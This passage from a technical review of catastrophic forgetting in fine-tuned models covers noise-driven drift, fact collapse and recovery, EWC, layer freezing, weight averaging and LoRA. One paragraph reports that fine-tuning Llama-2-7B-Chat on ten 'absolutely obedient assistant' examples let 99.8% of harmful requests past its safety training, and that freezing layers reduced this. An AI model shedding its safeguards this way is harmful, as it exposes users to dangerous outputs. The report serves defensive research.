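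The scaling also predicts that if two models learn the new task equally well, the weights of the one trained at the higher learning rate will move more at random. A steady push needs *D*/η steps to learn the task, and over those steps the noise moves the weights by η × √(*D*/η), or √(*D* × η). A tenfold higher learning rate would therefore cause about 3.2 times as much random movement.

Rofin and colleagues found a difference in this direction in four real models with about one billion weights each. At the same loss on the fine-tuning data, the models trained at higher learning rates had lost more of their general abilities, and the main directions of their hidden states had rotated further from the original ones. But most of this difference arose early in fine-tuning, when little noise should have accumulated. Rofin and colleagues argue that larger steps cause more rotation for the same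 reduction in loss, because a step twice as large rotates the hidden states about twice as far but reduces the loss by less than twice as much. The hidden states of real models may therefore drift early in fine-tuning in a way that the grammar model barely shows.

### Weight decay and a pull toward the original weights

If random movement away from the pretrained weights causes the slow loss, then anything that limits this movement should delay it. Luo and colleagues compared two small corrections, applied to every weight *w* after each step:

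weight decay: *w* ← *w* − ηλ*w*

pull toward the original: *w* ← *w* − ηλ(*w* − *w*₀)

where *w*₀ is the pretrained value and λ sets the strength. Weight decay, a standard part of many training recipes, shrinks weights toward zero. The other correction moves them back toward where they started.

Training on the kept rules repairs only what those rules need, so damage to anything used only by the deleted rules is not repaired. Weight decay and a pull toward the original weights each take about 1/(ηλ) steps to have their full effect. Weight decay made the representations deteriorate sooner whenever this time was shorter than the noise alone would have needed to degrade them. A weak pull toward the original weights delayed the deterioration, and a strong enough one prevented it throughout runs of up to ten million steps.

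The pull is so effective because it limits how far random steps can move a weight. With steps of size η, a weight under this pull eventually fluctuates around its original value by about √(η/2λ), no matter how long training lasts. If η is 0.0001 and λ is 0.1, the fluctuation is about 0.022. Without the pull, ten million random steps would move the weight by about 0.32.

Neither correction changed how soon the model stopped producing deleted rules. It stopped long before 1/(ηλ) steps had passed, and this required only a small change in the weights, which the fine-tuning gradient maintained against even the strongest pull. A penalty on weight change can therefore preserve a representation without preserving the output.

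In ordinary fine-tuning, weight decay probably matters much less. With η at 0.00001 and λ at 0.1, it takes a million steps to have its full effect, and few fine-tuning runs last nearly that long.

### English, French and Python

The bilingual model, with about 34 million weights, learned from documents that switched at random between English and French from sentence to sentence. Fine-tuning it on English alone resembles deleting half of the grammar's rules.

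The slow stage came much sooner here than in the grammar, starting soon after step 100. By step 1,000 of 100,000, the model needed almost as much training to relearn French as a model that had seen only English needed to learn it. The same pattern appeared with French as the kept language, with Turkish in place of French, and without weight decay.

This is good evidence that the order of the losses isn't specific to the grammar. But Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the bilingual model at only one learning rate, so we can't tell whether noise or something faster damaged the French representations.

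They also fine-tuned two released models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, on Python files with either the indentation or the way of inserting values into text standardised. The models' output and representations of the removed styles changed at different times only "in limited cases".

All of these experiments narrow what a model already knows. When Luo and colleagues instead replaced the grammar's rules at one level with newly drawn ones, the model had to relearn that level and those above it, one level at a time. They leave a full analysis of such cases to future work, so the two-stage pattern may not apply to fine-tuning that teaches a model something new.

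### Facts that disappear and come back

When a model learns new facts, its recall of old ones can fall and then partly return. This happened in OLMo while it trained only on facts about invented people. To find out why, Palit and colleagues used a small transformer that had learned only invented biographies.

The biographies give each person six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The researchers split the possible answers for each attribute in half. One group of 2,000 people had answers only from the first half, and another group of 2,000 had answers only from the second. Once the transformer could recall every attribute of everyone in both groups, the researchers fine-tuned it on 500 new people.

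When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both old groups declined slowly. When all the new answers came from the second half, recall of the first group fell to 12% within a few dozen steps, partly recovered as the model learned the new people, and then declined again, slowly and permanently. Palit and colleagues call these stages collapse, recovery and erosion.

Even when performance was at its lowest, the model still ranked the right answer above every other answer from the same half for 86% of the old facts. For example, if Boston and Denver were in the first half and Chicago and Miami in the second, the model would still rank Boston above Denver for someone born in Boston, but its top answer would now be Chicago.

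Training speed affected when the recovery began, but in terms of learning, the turning point barely moved. With different learning rates and batch sizes, recall was lowest anywhere from step 34 to step 100. At each of those points, the model had learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts. (With only 125 new people, the turning point came later, at 89%, and the collapse was shallower.)

### A memory made of two matrices

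To explain the recovery, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler model, an associative memory that stores facts as links between keys and answers. A key stands for the question, such as where a particular person was born. Each key is a vector

*k*ᵢ = √α × μ + √(1 − α) × *e*ᵢ

Here μ is the same for every fact, while *e*ᵢ is a random vector specific to fact *i*. In real text, the shared part might come from the wording of the question and the specific part from the person's name. If α is 0.5, any two keys have a dot product of about 0.5.

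The memory multiplies the key by a matrix *W*₁ to get a hidden state, rescales that state to a fixed length, and multiplies it by a second matrix *W*₂ to get a score for every answer. The rescaling is called normalisation, and transformers do something similar in every layer.

When the memory learns a new fact, the gradient changes the hidden state of every other fact in proportion to the overlap between their keys. Since each pair of keys overlaps by about α, every old hidden state moves by almost the same amount in the same direction:

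movement of an old hidden state ≈ −α × (average error on the new facts)

The new answers all come from the second half, so every error in this average includes the same push toward it. This produces a common shift that raises the scores of second-half answers for every question. If the new answers came from both halves, the errors would largely cancel.

Suppose the scores for a person's birthplace are 5 for Boston, 3 for Denver, 2 for Chicago and 1 for Miami. If the shift adds 4 to both second-half cities, Chicago and Miami, then Chicago has the highest score, 6. Boston still scores above Denver, so the memory still has the fact but no longer produces it.

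The shift grows quickly because all the new facts contribute to it. Each new fact affects its own hidden state with a weight of only 1/N, where N is the number of new facts. With 128 new facts and an α of 0.5, the shared part of the errors has 64 times as much weight as the error on any single fact. The model therefore learns which half the new answers are in long before it learns which answer belongs to which person.

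### Why the shift reverses

Normalisation makes the common shift disappear again. If the part of a hidden state specific to one fact has length 1, and the shift adds a perpendicular part of length *s*, rescaling the total to length 1 shrinks the specific part to 1/√(1 + *s*²). A shift of 1 reduces it to 0.71, and a shift of 3 to 0.32.

At first, this reduction helps. The memory has never seen the new people, so the specific parts of their hidden states point to wrong answers, and shrinking these parts makes the errors smaller. Once the memory has learned the new people, their specific parts point to the right answers, and shrinking them does harm. Training then reduces the shift. In the researchers' equation, the shift changes at a rate proportional to

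σ × *g*shared − *s* × *g*specific

where σ is the length of the specific part. The two *g* terms measure how much the shared direction and the specific parts favour the right answers to the new questions over the memory's current predictions. Early on, *g*specific is negative and the shift grows. When it turns positive, the shift shrinks. By then *g*shared is close to zero, because every prediction is already in the correct half.

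Each assumption was necessary. With less overlap between keys, or with new answers from both halves, forgetting was only gradual. Without normalisation, the old facts collapsed and never came back.

Erosion also occurs because each old hidden state, besides undergoing the common shift, moves a little individually, depending on which new keys are close to its key, and nothing reverses these movements. When the memory got an old fact wrong, it was twice as likely to give the answer of the new fact with the most similar key as that of a randomly chosen new fact. This fits the experiments with invented place names, in which names that resembled real cities did the most damage.

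### Removing the shift

If the common shift causes the collapse, removing it should restore recall of the old facts. In the associative memory, removing it raised recall at its lowest point from 17% to 100%. In the small transformer with feed-forward layers, subtracting the average change in the old facts' scores raised recall from 53% to 99%. A version with only attention layers also recovered almost completely.

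Removing the shift from a pretrained model is harder because people can ask for its facts in many ways. Palit and colleagues therefore edited OLMo by subtracting the largest piece of the change in each weight matrix, which should contain most of the shift. The table shows the same edit in the small transformers, where they could check it.

| Model | Lowest point (%) | Lowest point, edited (%) | End of run (%) | End of run, edited (%) |
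|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, attention only | 12 | 57 | 29 | 37 |
| Small transformer with feed-forward layers | 54 | 100 | 73 | 88 |

At the lowest point, the edit's change to the old facts' hidden states in the small transformers aligned closely with the common shift, with a cosine of 0.75 in the attention-only version and 0.97 in the other. By the end of the run, the cosines had dropped to 0.22 and 0.49. The edit therefore works best early, before the changes specific to each fact build up.

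The mechanism may also explain why OLMo's recall never recovered on its own when the new facts were about real products. It is often possible to guess a product's manufacturer from its name, but not an invented person's employer. For products, a shift in a direction shared by all the new facts can therefore keep improving the answers, so training would not reverse it. Palit and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of facts differ in other ways and that they tested only one pretrained model.

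When the researchers blocked the shared direction throughout the associative memory's fine-tuning, they prevented the collapse but didn't protect the old facts in the long run. After 5,000 steps, the memory recalled 45% of those facts, compared with 51% when they had let the collapse happen.

### Where the two accounts differ

In both sets of experiments, the output fails first while most of the information survives, and a slower process then destroys some of it. The old facts return on their own, but the deleted rules never do. The grammar model's fine-tuning sentences constantly present places where a deleted rule could apply, but the correct answer never uses it. The new biographies never contradict the facts about the old people. Those facts are only hidden, as a side effect of learning something else.

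The explanations of the slow loss also differ. In the grammar, it comes from the randomness of the batches. Palit and colleagues' equations contain no such randomness, and in them old facts erode because their keys resemble those of new ones. Both explanations could be right for their own data. A grammatical sentence can continue in several ways, so even a perfect model gets a slightly different gradient from every batch, and the noise never stops. A person has only one birthplace, so once the model has learned it, the gradients nearly vanish and erosion in the memory slows.

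Changing the learning rate could show which process dominates in a given model. In the equations for the memory, tripling the learning rate makes everything happen three times as fast, including the erosion. If noise were causing the slow loss, the loss would happen nine times as fast. Palit and colleagues have already found that higher learning rates made the collapse deeper as well as earlier, and their equations don't predict the greater depth.

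### A theorem about unavoidable spillover

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that, under certain conditions, fine-tuning must affect behaviour outside its data, a question neither experiment settles.

A model with two weights is enough to illustrate forgetting. Its output for an input (*x*₁, *x*₂) is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. We want the output for (1, 1) to rise by 2 and the output for (1, 0) to stay the same.

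| Change to the weights | Distance moved | Change for (1, 1) | Change for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The change in the second row has exactly the effect we want. But gradient descent makes the change in the first row, because the gradient for the training example (1, 1) points along (1, 1). Here the shorter movement causes the unwanted effect, so penalising distance would only strengthen the bias towards it.

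The theorem extends this to models of any shape. Spillover is half the average squared change in the model's outputs on some other set of inputs. Informally,

spillover ≥ constant × (γ × *r* / σ)²

where *r* is the total change the training examples require, and σ is the most that moving the weights by one unit can change the model's outputs on those examples. The weights must therefore move by at least about *r*/σ. The overlap γ is the least that a unit of movement, in any direction gradient descent can use, changes the outputs on the other inputs. If γ is above zero, the other outputs have to change.

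The proof requires a squared loss, few training examples, weights that stay close enough to their starting point for the model to behave almost linearly, and gradient descent that fits the examples. Language models learn with a different loss. The bound also gets weaker with more examples because γ is a minimum over directions, which number the examples times the outputs. For GPT-2, with its 50,257 possible tokens, 50 single-token examples would give about 2.5 million directions. If even one of them hardly affects the other inputs, the guaranteed minimum spillover is close to zero. The theorem counts every change as spillover, including improvements, so spillover isn't necessarily forgetting.

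Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on small models with 32 training examples. As they increased the overlap between the two sets of inputs from none to complete, average spillover rose from 0.003 to 0.156 in a linear model and from 0.006 to 0.149 in a small attention network. In another experiment, spillover was larger for inputs further from the training examples, which they take as evidence that closeness can't explain it. But they moved the inputs further away by making them larger, which makes the result less surprising, because doubling an input to a linear model doubles the change in its output.

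A penalty for moving away from the original weights substantially reduced movement in the attention network, but large overlaps still caused large spillover. Luo and colleagues likewise found that a pull toward the original weights prevented the slow random drift, which depends on large distances, but had no effect on the fast change in output, which needs very little movement. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* similarly reports that models whose weights moved equally far could lose very different amounts of general ability.

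### How far invented data can stand for real fine-tuning

The experiments with deleted rules show that a model's output and representations can fail at very different times, and those with biographies show that recall can return without any training on the old facts. These tasks are invented, so it is harder to tell from them how often either happens in real fine-tuning. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026), which also uses invented facts, lists among its limitations the gap between synthetic and real data and the small size of the models that researchers can practically train many times.

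Palit and colleagues' mechanism has the better support in a real model, because the same edit worked in OLMo. But they chose new answers that never began with the same token as an old one, which made a common shift likely. When new and old answers overlapped, the small transformer forgot slowly from the start instead of collapsing and then recovering. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents will usually add facts whose answers overlap with old ones.

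The noise explanation is harder to apply to a real model, such as the film website's. Suppose that model trains on the site's fifty thousand reviews three times, in batches of 32 and at a learning rate of 0.00001, which takes about 4,700 steps. Accumulated noise depends on *t* × η², so this run would accumulate about as much as 47 steps of the grammar model's fine-tuning at 0.0001. Judging by the grammar experiments, which ran for up to ten million steps, slow drift would hardly matter.

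Results from the bilingual model suggest otherwise. Its French representations began to deteriorate after about 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.00006, which by the same calculation is equivalent to only 36 steps at 0.0001. If noise caused that deterioration, the website's model could already be at the start of the slow stage when its training ends. The conversion is rough because the models differ in size, data and batch size. The obvious next test is to fine-tune the bilingual model at several learning rates.

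## Limiting drift by restricting which weights change and how far

Fine-tuning can harm old abilities only by changing the model's weights, so an obvious precaution is to restrict those changes by pulling the weights back toward their original values, freezing some of them, or training only a small set of added weights. But these restrictions can easily block useful changes along with harmful ones.

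### Penalising changes to important weights

Suppose fine-tuning changes the weights from *w*₀ to *w*₀ + *d*. If the change is small, the loss on an old task becomes approximately

*L*old(*w*₀ + *d*) ≈ *L*old(*w*₀) + Σ *g*ᵢ*d*ᵢ + ½ Σ *H*ᵢⱼ*d*ᵢ*d*ⱼ

where *g*ᵢ is the slope of the old loss along weight *i*, and *H*ᵢⱼ is its curvature, or how much that slope changes when weight *j* moves. If training on the old task ended near a minimum, the slopes are close to zero and only the curvature matters.

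*H* has an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too many to store for a model with billions of them. Keeping only the diagonal entries gives

rise in old loss ≈ ½ Σ *H*ᵢᵢ*d*ᵢ²

Adding an estimate of this to the new task's loss gives the quadratic penalty:

*L*(*w*) = *L*new(*w*) + (λ/2) Σ *F*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *w*₀ᵢ)²

Here *F*ᵢ is the estimated curvature and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If all the *F*ᵢ are equal, the penalty becomes the uniform pull toward the original weights that prevented the slow, noisy drift in Luo and colleagues' grammar model.

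*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which gives each weight its own penalty strength, *F*ᵢ. This is the Fisher information, the average squared derivative of the log probability of the answer with respect to that weight. Near a minimum it equals the curvature of the loss, and computing it requires only ordinary gradients. For the image classifiers in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), 200 images were enough for a fairly stable estimate.

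For example, suppose a model has two weights, and the old task's loss has curvature 100 along the first and 1 along the second. The new task's loss is ½(*d*₁ + *d*₂ − 2)², which is lowest when the weight changes *d*₁ and *d*₂ add up to 2.

| Training | *d*₁ | *d*₂ | Sum | Rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50.5 |
| Equal penalty of 8 on both weights | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
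| EWC with λ = 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 1.9 |

A penalty that is the same for every weight and strong enough to protect the old task blocks four fifths of the change the new task needs. EWC protects the old task equally well but lets the model learn almost all of the new one, because it leaves the second weight nearly free to move.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then the same digits with their pixels shuffled in a fixed way. With an equal penalty on every weight, the network forgot much less but couldn't learn the second task properly. With EWC, it did well on both. They also trained a network on ten Atari games and scored it on each, with a maximum of one point for reaching human level. Its total score stayed below one without EWC, but with EWC it learned to play several games.

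EWC can misjudge which changes are harmful because it ignores how weights interact. Suppose changing two weights by *d*₁ and *d*₂ makes the old task's loss ½(*d*₁ + *d*₂)². Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the loss unchanged, while raising both by 1 adds 2. EWC's diagonal estimate of the increase is 1 in both cases. EWC also needs examples of the old task to calculate *F*, and many developers don't release their pretraining data. For longer sequences of tasks, Kirkpatrick and colleagues propose adding a further penalty for each task, but *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that they derived the penalty only for two tasks and that its use for more is disputed.

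EWC barely helped when Zheng and colleagues tried it on their invented biographies. With a λ of one million, it raised final accuracy on the old questions only from 11.2% to 13.5%. With a λ of ten million, that accuracy fell to 9.3%, and accuracy on the new task dropped from 99.9% to 94.4%. They attribute the failure to Fisher values that didn't single out the lower layers, where they think the important changes happen. EWC may also have failed because the model had answered the old questions almost perfectly. Its gradients on them would then be close to zero, so the loss would look flat around the original weights even if it rose steeply a little further away.

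*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) provides better evidence for a penalty of this kind, applied to the weights that LoRA adds. LoRA with the penalty preserved about 4 points more of the old performance than plain LoRA. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting further but slowed learning, and the method worked better with a broader sample of old data.

### Freezing the lower layers

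Freezing a weight is like putting an infinite penalty on changing it, and requires no old data. If the input embeddings and all the layers up to a certain point are frozen, the hidden states up to that point stay exactly the same, though the layers above can still change.

Freezing worked much better than EWC on the biographies. Accuracy on the old questions was 44.2% when the lowest seven layers and the input embeddings were frozen and training was stopped once accuracy on the new task passed 99%. Freezing eight layers gave 42.5% with early stopping and 39.7% without it. Brief retraining on other old questions had brought accuracy back to 96%, so freezing still failed to prevent more than half of the avoidable loss.

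It may seem odd to freeze the lower layers, since hidden states usually drift most in the upper ones. But a change low in the network affects the input to every layer above. Zheng and colleagues prove that in a stack of *L* simple linear layers, the final output can move by at most

*L* × ε × (1 + δ)^(*L* − 1) × (size of the input)

where ε limits how much each layer's weights change and δ limits how large they are. Freezing some of the layers lowers this maximum. However, every layer contributes equally to it, so the formula gives no reason to freeze the lower layers instead of the upper ones. The better argument is empirical. In the biography model, training on the new people first undid changes from the old task and then moved the lower layers' weights in quite different directions.

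The best number of layers to freeze depends on the new task. The table shows scores, in per cent, from three experiments, measured after the last task in a sequence.

| New tasks | Nothing frozen | Lowest 3 layers frozen | Lowest 6 layers frozen | Best result when freezing began after the first task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight varied tasks, including code and mathematics | 47.4 | 53.2 | 51.9 | 50.3 (3 layers) |
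| Ten rounds of changing facts | 62.5 | 53.8 | 51.5 | 70.9 (1 layer) |
| Ten rounds of learning new concepts | 36.0 | 33.7 | 30.3 | 42.2 (2 layers) |

Freezing layers from the start helped with the varied tasks, which resembled things the model could already do, but made the model worse at learning new facts and concepts. For those, letting the model learn the format in the first round and then freezing only one or two layers worked better.

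Freezing layers had its largest effect in a test of safety training. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient assistant. The share of harmful requests that got past its safety training was 99.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, 79.6% with three layers frozen, and 1.2% with six. The researchers don't present freezing as a defence against deliberate attacks, since an attacker who controls the training could unfreeze the layers.

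### Training the output layer first

A new output layer added to an encoder starts with random weights. Many of the model's errors early in training therefore come from that layer, but training changes the layers below it to compensate.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analyse this in a model whose output is *v* · *Bx*. The matrix *B* turns an input *x* into features, and *v* is the output layer. For one training example, gradient descent changes *B* in proportion to

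(error) × *v* *x*ᵀ

This changes the features of inputs that resemble *x* but not those of inputs orthogonal to it. The output layer adapts to the changed features and then works badly on the unchanged ones. Stopping early doesn't solve this, because the mismatch begins as soon as training starts.

Their remedy is to train *v* alone until it works well, then train everything. Others had already used this two-step method, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, but not to improve accuracy on unfamiliar data. On ten image datasets, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on images like those in training and 59% on unfamiliar ones. Training only the output layer averaged 83% and 66%. The two-step method beat full fine-tuning by about 1 point on familiar images and 10 points on unfamiliar ones, and it changed the features 10 to 100 times less.

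The unfamiliar images still belonged to the new task, so these scores don't measure how well the model kept its other abilities. But its features changed much less, which suggests that it would keep more of them.

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) extends the explanation to text classifiers. In their approximation, the change in the features is proportional to the size of the output layer's weights, while the change in the scores is proportional to the square of that size. If training the output layer first doubles the size of its weights, the same change in the scores requires half the change in the features. Larger weights can make the model's probabilities too extreme, but dividing all the scores by a constant afterwards corrects this.

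The method helps less if the pretrained features are poor, since they then need to change. It also helps little when a generative model keeps its output head. The film website's model, for example, can already write "positive" and "negative", so it has no randomly initialized layer to train first.

### Averaging old and new weights

One can also fine-tune a model normally and then move its weights part of the way back:

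*w*(α) = (1 − α) × *w*₀ + α × *w*₁

Here *w*₁ is the set of fine-tuned weights, and α ranges from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the fine-tuned model). *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced this method for fine-tuning image classifiers without losing their accuracy on unfamiliar images. It drew on earlier evidence that averaging can work for models that share part of their training.

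The second-order expansion shows why a compromise can keep most of both abilities. Suppose the old loss has its minimum at *w*₀, the new loss has its minimum at *w*₁, and both are exactly quadratic between them. Then

rise in old loss = α² × (rise without averaging)

lost improvement on the new task = (1 − α)² × (full improvement)

With α at 0.5, the model avoids 75% of the damage and keeps 75% of the improvement, while with α at 0.7 it avoids 51% and keeps 91%. If the weights have moved a long way, the losses may not be close to quadratic, and the averaged model can then do much worse.

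In *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025), Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues compared averaging with other methods on ResNet-18, an image classifier. They fine-tuned it separately on six datasets and measured its average accuracy on those datasets and on ImageNet, its original training dataset.

| Method | ImageNet (%) | New datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.8 | – |
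| Full fine-tuning | 19.6 | 89.1 |
| Pull toward the original weights | 34.8 | 88.1 |
| Average of old and new weights | 54.2 | 80.2 |
| Output layer only | 69.8 | 73.6 |

Averaging recovered 69% of the lost ImageNet accuracy but lowered accuracy on the new datasets by 9 points. Penalizing distance from the original weights lowered it by only one point but left most of the forgetting. In the digit experiment, a penalty applied equally to all weights had protected the old task but prevented the network from learning the new one, so results with this method depend heavily on the penalty's strength.

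Averaging the fine-tuned and original weights occasionally reduces forgetting without lowering the score on the new task. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model learned to identify bird species. Moving its weights halfway back to their original values raised one score on a held-out bird collection from 71.6 to 82.3, close to its original level, and slightly raised the score on the new task, from 91.1 to 91.5. This result comes from a single run.

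There is less evidence for language models. *A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting* (2026) trained OPT-1.3b, a model with 1.3 billion weights, on Wikipedia articles and compared averaging with projection methods. Projection methods allow only weight changes Δ*W* that satisfy *K*Δ*W* = 0, where the rows of *K* are a layer's inputs on old text. This keeps the layer's output on that text the same. For the same amount of forgetting, the projection methods learned slightly more than averaging did, but none of the differences were statistically significant. With only three runs per method, this doesn't show that the methods are equally good.

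Partly undoing fine-tuning failed on the biographies. Zheng and colleagues subtracted various fractions of the weight change that occurred early in training. The best compromise raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 31% but lowered accuracy on the new ones to 96%. Averaging two models' weights can only produce a model on the line between them, and here no model on that line did well on both tasks.

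### Low-rank updates

LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, freezes each original matrix *W*₀ and trains two thin matrices beside it:

*W* = *W*₀ + *s* × *AB*

If *W*₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, then at rank 16 *A* is 4,096 by 16 and *B* is 16 by 4,096. *W*₀ has 16,777,216 weights, while *A* and *B* together have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072, or 0.8% as many. *B* starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. The constant *s* scales the update.

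A low rank doesn't guarantee that the update is harmless. As Wu shows, if one writes the update as a sum of pieces σⱼ*v*ⱼ*u*ⱼᵀ, each of which responds to inputs along the direction *v*ⱼ, the layer's outputs on old inputs *K* change by

‖*K*Δ*W*‖² = Σ σⱼ² × ‖*Kv*ⱼ‖²

The number of pieces in a weight update matters less than their size and how closely the old inputs align with their directions. One large piece along a direction that all the old inputs share can do more damage than a thousand pieces at right angles to those inputs.

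Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained the model on code or mathematics, either by further pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens or by fine-tuning on questions with answers. Retention is the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. The new-task columns below show the best score at any point in training, and the retention columns show scores late in training, so the two can come from different checkpoints. LoRA has rank 256 unless stated otherwise.

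| Training | New task, full (%) | New task, LoRA (%) | Retention, full (%) | Retention, LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, further pretraining | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Code, questions and answers | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 (rank 64) |
| Mathematics, further pretraining | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics, questions and answers | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

LoRA's advantage in retention is large for code and tiny for mathematics. It also depends on the rank. After four passes over the code questions, the new-task score rose from 35.8% at rank 16 to 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256, but forgetting generally increased too.

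Methods that change a model less tend to cause less forgetting, so they should be compared using models that have learned the new task equally well. On the code questions, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning with less forgetting. On the mathematics questions, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting. Weight decay and randomly switching off parts of attention, two common ways to prevent overfitting, led to about as much forgetting as ordinary full fine-tuning.

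In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues also compared models with equal accuracy on the new task. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on six classification tasks and measured how much worse it became at predicting hidden words in its pretraining text. LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning on all six, so it doesn't retain more merely because it learns less.

Shuttleworth and colleagues then examined how the weight matrices had changed. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the largest components of each original matrix. LoRA usually added large new components, called intruder dimensions, whose directions were unlike any of the original ones. Across RoBERTa models trained with different learning rates and for different lengths of time, the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting. In Llama-2-7B, the correlation was 0.59.

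To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, they shrank the largest one in each matrix. In a Llama model trained on mathematics, shrinking it to 30% of its size reduced forgetting by a third and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Shrinking pieces of similar size from the original model increased forgetting. This is an imperfect control because shrinking an intruder partly undoes the fine-tuning, while shrinking an original piece damages the original model. A fairer control would shrink another part of LoRA's update by the same amount. Still, the result resembles that of Palit and colleagues, who restored many old facts by removing the largest piece of the change in each matrix. Their model had been fully fine-tuned, so a few directions can account for much of the forgetting even without LoRA.

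LoRA can also cause more forgetting than full fine-tuning. This happened in RoBERTa at high learning rates, and also when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained it on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next task. Performance on earlier tasks declined faster with LoRA, and fastest at low ranks. The team retrained the output layer for each task before testing on that task, so a mismatched output layer can't explain the decline.

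Later results are also mixed. *Least but not Last* (2026) reports one comparison in which forgetting was 6.6 points with LoRA and 5.3 with full fine-tuning, and another in which it was 0.4 with LoRA and 2.7 with full fine-tuning. In the first comparison, starting LoRA from medium-sized pieces of the original matrices reduced forgetting to about 2 points and gave slightly higher accuracy on the new tasks. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024), a theoretical study, suggests that forgetting may set in abruptly once the update is large enough or the network deep enough. The study uses a much simplified model of attention, but its result would help explain why LoRA limits forgetting well in some experiments and poorly in others.

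### Writing new knowledge into a memory table

A lookup table can keep changes more local than LoRA, which alters weights that the model uses for every text. The Qwen model in Wu's experiment has a table with 320 million rows. At its second layer, the model reads 16 of these rows for each token, half chosen by the last two tokens and half by the last three. If none of the rows read for a text have changed, the model's hidden states and output for that text stay exactly the same.

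In the seven-language experiment, Wu trained the model on 5,000 examples of each language. When Wu trained the memory table, only the rows read for those examples could change, or 0.21% of the table across all seven languages. Below, "shared LoRA" is the run with a single module, and "merged LoRA" is the run with a new module for each language, which Wu merged into the weights before starting the next language. The results show, as percentages, how far the hidden states for general problems had moved by the end and how many inflected words, mathematics problems and programming problems the model got right.

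| Weights trained | Drift, mathematics | Drift, code | Inflections right just after learning | Inflections right at the end | Mathematics problems solved | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 55.5 | 79.7 |
| Memory table | 26 | 15 | 63.2 | 56.9 | 53.1 | 85.9 |
| Merged LoRA | 64 | 35 | 75.0 | 69.0 | 73.4 | 85.9 |
| Shared LoRA | 97 | 39 | 75.9 | 65.8 | 25.0 | 81.3 |

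With the memory table, drift on mathematics reached 25% after the first language and then stayed about the same. With shared LoRA, it grew from 46% to 97%. With merged LoRA, it peaked at 76% after five languages and ended at 64%. The table's drift stayed low because changes from successive languages largely cancelled. If the changes had been at right angles to each other, the squared final drift would have equalled the sum of their squared sizes. The squared final drift was 15% of that sum for the table, 41% for merged LoRA and 56% for shared LoRA.

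The memory table's main drawback was weaker learning, especially of the hardest languages. Just after training on Northern Sami, the model got 13 of 64 test words right with the memory table, compared with 31 or 32 with LoRA. For Navajo, it got 6 right, compared with 23 with LoRA.

The languages also interfered with each other inside the table. Each language shared 1,277 to 4,911 rows with earlier ones, including rows for the prompt wording that appeared in every example. By layer 9, the hidden states for earlier languages had moved by 31%, compared with 4% for general mathematics and code. This explains why the model forgot earlier languages as badly with the table as with shared LoRA.

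Wu concludes that a model that keeps learning indefinitely should write new knowledge only into the table, because growing drift will eventually damage its general abilities. The results don't yet show this damage for merged LoRA, which finished with the best inflection scores. It also solved more mathematics problems than the original model, though much of that gain came from giving more answers in a readable format. The case for the table therefore depends on what would happen after many more than seven tasks. The tasks were also all of one kind, and more varied ones might change rows that general text uses more often.

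The comparison used only one random seed and one order of languages. It also left out full fine-tuning, so although merged LoRA beat shared LoRA, it may still be worse than full fine-tuning, as Shuttleworth and colleagues found. The LoRA modules had 2.8 billion weights, while the table had about 16 million trained numbers per language, which may explain some of the table's weaker learning. In a separate test, Wu added an empty table to Llama-3-8B. General drift was again lowest with the table, at 5% for mathematics and 7% for code. Merged LoRA again led to the least forgetting, although it had more training examples here.

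Wu also cites *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), in which Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues argue that training a small part of a large memory inside the model causes less forgetting than LoRA or full fine-tuning. Wu found less drift on general text too, but merged LoRA preserved recently learned tasks better. Wu suggests freezing the memory rows for the prompt's wording, or giving each task its own copy of them, but hasn't tested either.

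## Limiting drift through the training data and targets

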